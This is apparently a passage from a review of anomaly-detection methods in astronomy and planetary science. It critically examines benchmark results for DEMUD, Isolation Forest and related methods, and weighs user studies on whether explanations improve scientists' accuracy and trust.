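Detectors score well in the tests so far by choosing varied items, but a sky survey often needs to remove every bad measurement from its catalogue. *Machine-Assisted Discovery Through Identification and Explanation of Anomalies in Astronomical Surveys* (Wagstaff, Huff and Rebbapragada, 2021) compared four detectors on 11.9 million objects from the Dark Energy Survey, which has measured millions of galaxies. The survey team had released a first catalogue in June 2018 and, after 18 months of checking by hand, a cleaned version in December 2019. The researchers ran each detector on the first catalogue and counted how many of its roughly 5,000 top choices the survey team had later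 removed.

Isolation Forest's results matched the human checkers' most closely, so the researchers chose it over DEMUD and the other two methods. It cuts the data repeatedly, picking a feature and a threshold at random each time, until each object is separated from the rest. Unusual objects need fewer cuts. In the full run, it selected 14,491 objects as anomalies. People had removed 13,953 (96%) of them.

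DEMUD was at a disadvantage here because it gives low scores to objects similar to those it has already shown, which is useful elsewhere. Suppose a catalogue contains 1,000 nearly identical satellite trails and ten other faults, each of a different kind, and a user can look at 100 objects. A method that scores objects independently could fill all 100 places with satellite trails, and every one would count as correct. DEMUD would show one trail, add it to the model, and give the other 999 low scores. It might find all ten of the other faults, but it would then move on to unusual-looking good data. Only 11 of its 100 selections would count as correct, even though they included every kind of fault.

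The researchers still had to deal with repetition, which they did afterwards by sorting Isolation Forest's anomalies into 50 groups of similar objects that a person could review together. This keeps every faulty object on the list, but the reviewer doesn't have to check near-copies one at a time.

However, agreement with human checkers is an imperfect measure of discovery, because it counts any anomaly the checkers left in as an error. The researchers examined the 538 anomalies that people had not removed. Only 9% were normal objects, while 71% were measurement errors or corrupted data that the checkers had missed, and 20% were of possible scientific interest, including likely supernovae. Follow-up observations at Palomar Observatory showed that one of the anomalies was a compact, star-forming galaxy with extremely strong light from oxygen.

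#### No single winner

In 2022, Kerner and colleagues compared more detectors using DORA, a toolkit that runs several detectors on the same data. Their main measure was precision. If a test set had nine known outliers, for example, precision was the share of a detector's top nine choices that were known outliers. In the table, PCA works like static SVD, except that it gets its components from separate training data.

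| Test | Known outliers | DEMUD | PCA | Best result | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks photographed by Curiosity | 9 of 58 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 (Isolation Forest) | 0.14 |
| Locations wrongly recorded as maize fields | 37 of 113 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.49 (negative sampling) | 0.32 |
| Handwritten digits among pictures of clothing | 1,000 of 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 (DEMUD and PCA) | 0.50 |
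| Galaxies | 25,339 of 100,000 | Not run | 0.42 | 0.42 (PCA) | 0.25 |

Negative sampling, which trains a classifier to separate real data from artificial outliers, performed best on the maize data. No detector performed best on every test, and the researchers did not tune any of them. Some of the differences are also tiny, such as 0.56 against 0.44 on the Mars rocks, which means five correct choices against four.

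DEMUD and PCA had identical precision in all three tests that included both, probably because Kerner and colleagues first fitted each method to a large training set of 992 rocks, 6,757 locations or 60,000 pictures of clothing. Adding one more picture hardly changes a model already fitted to 60,000, so DEMUD had little chance to discount repeats. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether discounting repeats helps or hurts.

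An earlier rover study, *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues, 2020), had found much the same results. The researchers wanted Curiosity to choose its own ChemCam targets by novelty. The rover already carried AEGIS, software that picks rocks matching scientists' descriptions, such as large or dark. The researchers used 28 sols on which a mission scientist had identified at least one novel target. For each sol, every detector compared the new targets with those from earlier sols and chose two.

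A perfect detector would have chosen 54 novel targets. With the features that suited each method best, Isolation Forest chose 34, and Local RX, which compares each pixel with its surroundings, chose 33. DEMUD, PCA and RX each chose 32; RX measures how far a target lies from the earlier ones. AEGIS, which was not designed for this task, chose 23, and random choice averaged 14.5. Choosing by novelty clearly helped, but the top five methods were too close to say which was best.

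DEMUD and PCA made the same choice 55 times out of 56 when the features were raw pixels, but only 28 times when they were nine features describing brightness and shape. A large starting model therefore doesn't always make the two methods equivalent.

The ranking of the methods also changes with the scene. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target Selection* reports initial tests on three scenarios, in which Local RX most often ranked novel targets first, followed by DEMUD and AEGIS. *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images*, a 2021 conference paper by Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues, presents a scene of mineral veins where every method except Isolation Forest chose similar targets on the veins.

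The other scene contained two dark meteorites. In a colour image, every top choice was on a meteorite. In a grey image of the same place, none was, at least partly because the program that outlines candidate rocks had not outlined the meteorites, so no ranking method could select them.

More recent work has the same problem of leaving useful information out of the detector's input. *VAD4Space* (2026) is a benchmark for finding anomalies in planetary images. In its Mars part, detectors train only on typical geology and then have to separate typical scenes from novel ones. The original Mars images had six narrow colour bands, but the benchmark uses only the three ordinary colour channels. Meteorites and veins often stand out through small differences in the near infrared, which those three channels don't record.

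## Whether the explanations help people and earn trust

DEMUD's detection results would have been the same without its explanations, but Wagstaff and colleagues considered the explanations their main new contribution in 2013. They argued that scientists will adopt an automated method only if they can understand and trust its decisions. Scientists can understand residuals because these are in terms they already use, such as the percentage of potassium or the brightness at a wavelength. The explanations should therefore make scientists more likely to adopt DEMUD.

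This argument conflates understanding, accuracy, trust and adoption. A scientist understands a selection if she knows why DEMUD made it, and is accurate if she correctly identifies the item. She trusts DEMUD if she is willing to rely on its choices, and adopts it if she uses it in her regular work. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a geologist might understand that DEMUD picked a spectrum only for its overall brightness, and therefore trust its next choice less.

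Wagstaff and colleagues reported that scientists "strongly prefer" explained results to those from a "mute black box", and that these scientists had indicated that the explanations made DEMUD likely to be adopted. They gave no supporting data and did not say how many scientists they had asked or how. Two of the five researchers were planetary scientists, so some of the enthusiasm may have come from inside the project.

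### One scientist and twenty spectra

The 2013 paper did measure accuracy. A ChemCam scientist classified DEMUD's first 20 selections from the laboratory spectra into eight types (andesite, basalt, calcite, dolomite, limestone, olivine, rhodochrosite and siderite), first without explanations and then with them. Each explanation marked the largest 5% of the residuals and named the matching element where it was known.

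Overall accuracy rose from 25% to 50%, while random guessing would score about 13%. On the first ten spectra, accuracy rose from 40% to 90%. These figures also give the results for the last ten:

| Spectra | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| First ten | 4 | 9 |
| Last ten | 1 | 1 |
| All 20 | 5 | 10 |

The explanations helped only on the first ten spectra. On the last ten, the scientist did no better than guessing, with or without explanations. Wagstaff and colleagues suggested that the earlier spectra might have been easier, that the explanations for them might have highlighted larger differences, or that the scientist might have become tired. Later explanations may also be harder to use because they compare a spectrum with everything selected before it. "Less iron than expected" is harder to interpret after fifteen spectra than after three. This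 would matter in practice because someone searching a large data set may well go past the tenth selection.

A more basic problem with the design is that the scientist classified the same spectra twice, always with the explanations second, so some of the gain could have come from practice or a second look. A second scientist who saw the explanations first would have helped separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of repetition. With only one scientist, the test also can't show whether others would benefit.

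It is also unclear which part of the explanations helped. Rhodochrosite is the only one of the eight types with manganese as a main ingredient, so a label reading "more manganese" is nearly enough to identify it. A program that named the elements behind the tallest peaks might have helped too, but the researchers didn't test one. Still, the increase from four correct answers to nine is large enough to suggest that the explanations helped this scientist with the early spectra.

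### A barium peak that was probably titanium

Element names can also be wrong. In the 2014 run on Curiosity's spectra, the program labelled a peak at Thor_Lake as barium, but later work on trace elements found that it was probably titanium. The residual had an unexpectedly high peak at 453 nanometres (nm), and the program matched it to the closest peak in its element library, which was barium's at 455.4 nm. This was a loose match, since ChemCam's bands are on average only about 0.1 nm apart.

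Wagstaff and colleagues argued that DEMUD was still right to flag the spectrum, because an expert has to study overlapping peaks carefully to tell them apart. This is reasonable, since the peak did differ from what DEMUD had already selected. But anyone who trusted the label would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rock. The program already left peaks unnamed when they matched nothing in its library, and a stricter matching threshold would have left this one unnamed too.

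### When the explanation is a picture

The mistake at Thor_Lake came from the label, which the program added after DEMUD had chosen the spectrum. The residual is built into the method, so it always shows the differences that produced the score.

Lee and Wagstaff call a model "interpretable" if people can directly understand the terms in which it makes decisions, and "explainable" if a separate step has to describe its decisions afterwards in other terms. DEMUD is interpretable when its features are quantities such as the percentage of silicon. DEMUD-VIS uses neural-network features that mean nothing to a person, so it needs the extra step of making pictures.

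Those pictures can mislead even when the residual is correct, because the network that generates them may render it inaccurately. A scientist can compare a ChemCam residual with the original spectrum, but nobody can check a picture by reading the 4,096 numbers it represents. A test of the pictures is therefore weak evidence of how well people understand ordinary residuals.

### Twenty yellow pictures

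Lee and Wagstaff ran such a test in 2019 as an online survey. Participants saw the first 20 images that DEMUD-VIS had selected from a collection of yellow objects, in order of selection. They compared each image with the ones before it and said whether it showed a new type of object, a new aspect of a known type, only unimportant new details, or nothing new. They could also choose "Not sure / skip".

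Lee and Wagstaff randomly assigned participants to see the images either alone or with DEMUD-VIS's explanations. The explanations labelled the picture of the reconstruction "known content" and the picture of the residual "new content". They predicted that people who saw the explanations would choose "not sure" less often and "new type of object" more often.

Of the 399 people who responded, 280 finished. The completion rate was 80% without explanations (159 people) and 61% with them (121 people). Lee and Wagstaff took this as a sign that using the explanations required more effort or persistence. The uneven dropout also made the two groups less comparable, because those who finished with explanations tended to be more educated. If those who found the explanations confusing left, the remaining answers probably make the explanations look better than they were.

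Participants who saw explanations answered "not sure" more often than those who didn't, contrary to the first prediction. They gave 30 such answers out of 2,420 (1.2%), compared with 9 out of 3,180 (0.3%) without explanations. The difference was highly significant in the researchers' statistical test, but the test compared individual answers, and each participant gave 20, so a few indecisive people could account for most of the 30. The explanations also could not have reduced uncertainty much, since participants without them were hardly ever unsure.

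The second prediction did no better. "New type of object" answers were slightly more common with explanations, but the difference was not significant. When Lee and Wagstaff looked at the 20 images separately, they found differences for six:

- People with explanations more often chose "new type of object" for three images from classes they had already seen: corn with a green can, a daisy with a yellow centre, and some very green bananas. These were selections 14, 16 and 17.
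- They chose it less often for three images that really did introduce new classes, which were selections 2, 3 and 5.

Lee and Wagstaff suggested that the explanations confused people at first, but that people then learned to use them to notice finer details. They recommended more training beforehand, or a tutorial people could consult during the task. Their reading is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because DEMUD tends to select new classes early and variations on them later. Perhaps people took the labels literally. A picture labelled "known content" could make a new object seem familiar, and one labelled "new content" could make a familiar object seem new. This would produce the same pattern without any learning. Showing the images to each participant in a different order would help distinguish the two possibilities.

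It is also doubtful that the later differences were improvements. The survey offered the answer "new aspect" for cases like the green bananas, so "new type of object" was arguably wrong. The corn is a harder case because the can was a new object. If only a new image class counts as a new type of object, the explanations moved people towards the wrong answer on all six images.

Testing 20 images separately at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one apparent difference by chance, even if the explanations had no effect. Six images showed a difference, which is more than chance would normally produce, so the two groups probably did judge some images differently. But any one of the six differences could still be due to chance, and some could come from who finished the survey.

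### What newer studies have found

More recent research is broader, but most of it concerns AI systems that give an answer a person can accept or reject, such as a diagnosis. DEMUD only suggests what to look at, so a scientist who follows a bad suggestion may lose no more than a few minutes.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but only slightly better than with AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. This is another reason to be cautious about the doubling of accuracy in 2013, which came from an uncontrolled test with one person.

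In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and trust separately. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations showed which parts of an image resembled parts of the model's training images.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates. It fell to 14.3 when explanations were added, but this further drop was not significant. Six clinicians did better with explanations than with the estimates alone, and four did worse. Explanations slightly increased the clinicians' confidence in their own answers, but had no significant effect on how much they trusted the model or how closely they followed it.

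The clinicians' average comfort with using such a model in their practice also fell, from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 after it. The researchers did not ask about this between stages, so the explanations may not have caused the drop. The sample was small, at ten people, and the explanations always came last, as in the 2013 test. Still, the results do not support the idea that explanations reliably produce trust.

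Larger reviews give mixed results on trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a correlation of about 0.2 across 90 studies, so explainability accounted for only about 4% of the variation in trust. In the medical imaging review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. These counts don't show how large the benefits were. One of the improvements came from AI assistance that included explanations, so the explanations may not account for all of it.

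Lee and Wagstaff's view that people need to learn how to use explanations has some support. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When they received both, the combination tended to do better, though this result was uncertain. None of the studies gave the correct answers to some participants and withheld them from others, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

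DEMUD's users would struggle to get such feedback, because it may take years to find out whether an odd spectrum comes from a new mineral. They could practise on data with known answers, such as the laboratory spectra, before working with data from Mars.

### From proposals to use

In 2014, Wagstaff and colleagues proposed using DEMUD in Curiosity's daily operations. It would model all the ChemCam spectra from earlier Martian days, then rank each new day's spectra and explain the ranking. They did not report that the mission was already doing this.

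Wagstaff, Blaney and colleagues considered DEMUD for Europa Clipper, a NASA mission to Jupiter's moon Europa, in *Spectral Anomaly Detection for the Mapping Imaging Spectrometer for Europa (MISE)* (2019). The spacecraft can collect more data than it can transmit, so software on board could send the most unusual observations first. To test this, the researchers mixed the spectra of known minerals into individual pixels of older data from the Galileo spacecraft. DEMUD and RX found the altered pixels at about the same rate, so DEMUD's main advantage was its explanations. The researchers called the work a proof of concept.

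The 2020 rover study was also a proposal and did not test explanations. Wagstaff and colleagues wanted novelty detection to complement AEGIS, Curiosity's existing targeting software, but they still had to check whether the methods would run on the rover's 133 MHz processor with 16 megabytes of memory.

AEGIS had chosen more than 250 targets since 2016 and led the science team to use ChemCam more. Scientists specify the properties it looks for, so they can easily understand its choices. This fits the idea that people are more likely to adopt a system they understand. But AEGIS also lets the rover collect data without waiting for instructions from Earth, which may have done more to increase ChemCam's use.

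NASA's public archive of planetary images is a counterexample. *Mars Image Content Classification* (Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes neural networks that label images from Mars so that people can search them by content. By 2021, NASA had been using such classifiers for three years, although they gave no explanations. People searching for pictures of rover wheels can quickly see whether the results are right, so they may have little need to know how the classifier works. A scientist deciding whether a strange spectrum deserves weeks of study cannot check the result so quickly, and may need an explanation more.

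Wagstaff remained interested in explanations after she stopped using DEMUD. The Dark Energy Survey project used Isolation Forest to find anomalies instead, but still explained them. In a later talk abstract, Wagstaff said these explanations help scientists decide whether an anomaly is a data problem or a possible discovery. The abstract doesn't include measurements of how much they help.

Wagstaff also worked on an interpretable replacement for the Mars image classifier. *Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Vasu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of model as the ultrasound study, one that justifies each label by showing similar parts of training images. In the main comparison, accuracy on 600 test images fell from 79.5% to 74.8%, and the share of images the system would withhold for low confidence rose from 15.5% to 24.5%. Changing the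 training recovered about two percentage points of accuracy.

The team planned to deploy the new classifier despite this loss because it expected explanations to help users understand the results and report mistakes. It had not yet tested this with users, but it planned a study of how many examples to show them and how much feedback they would be willing to give.
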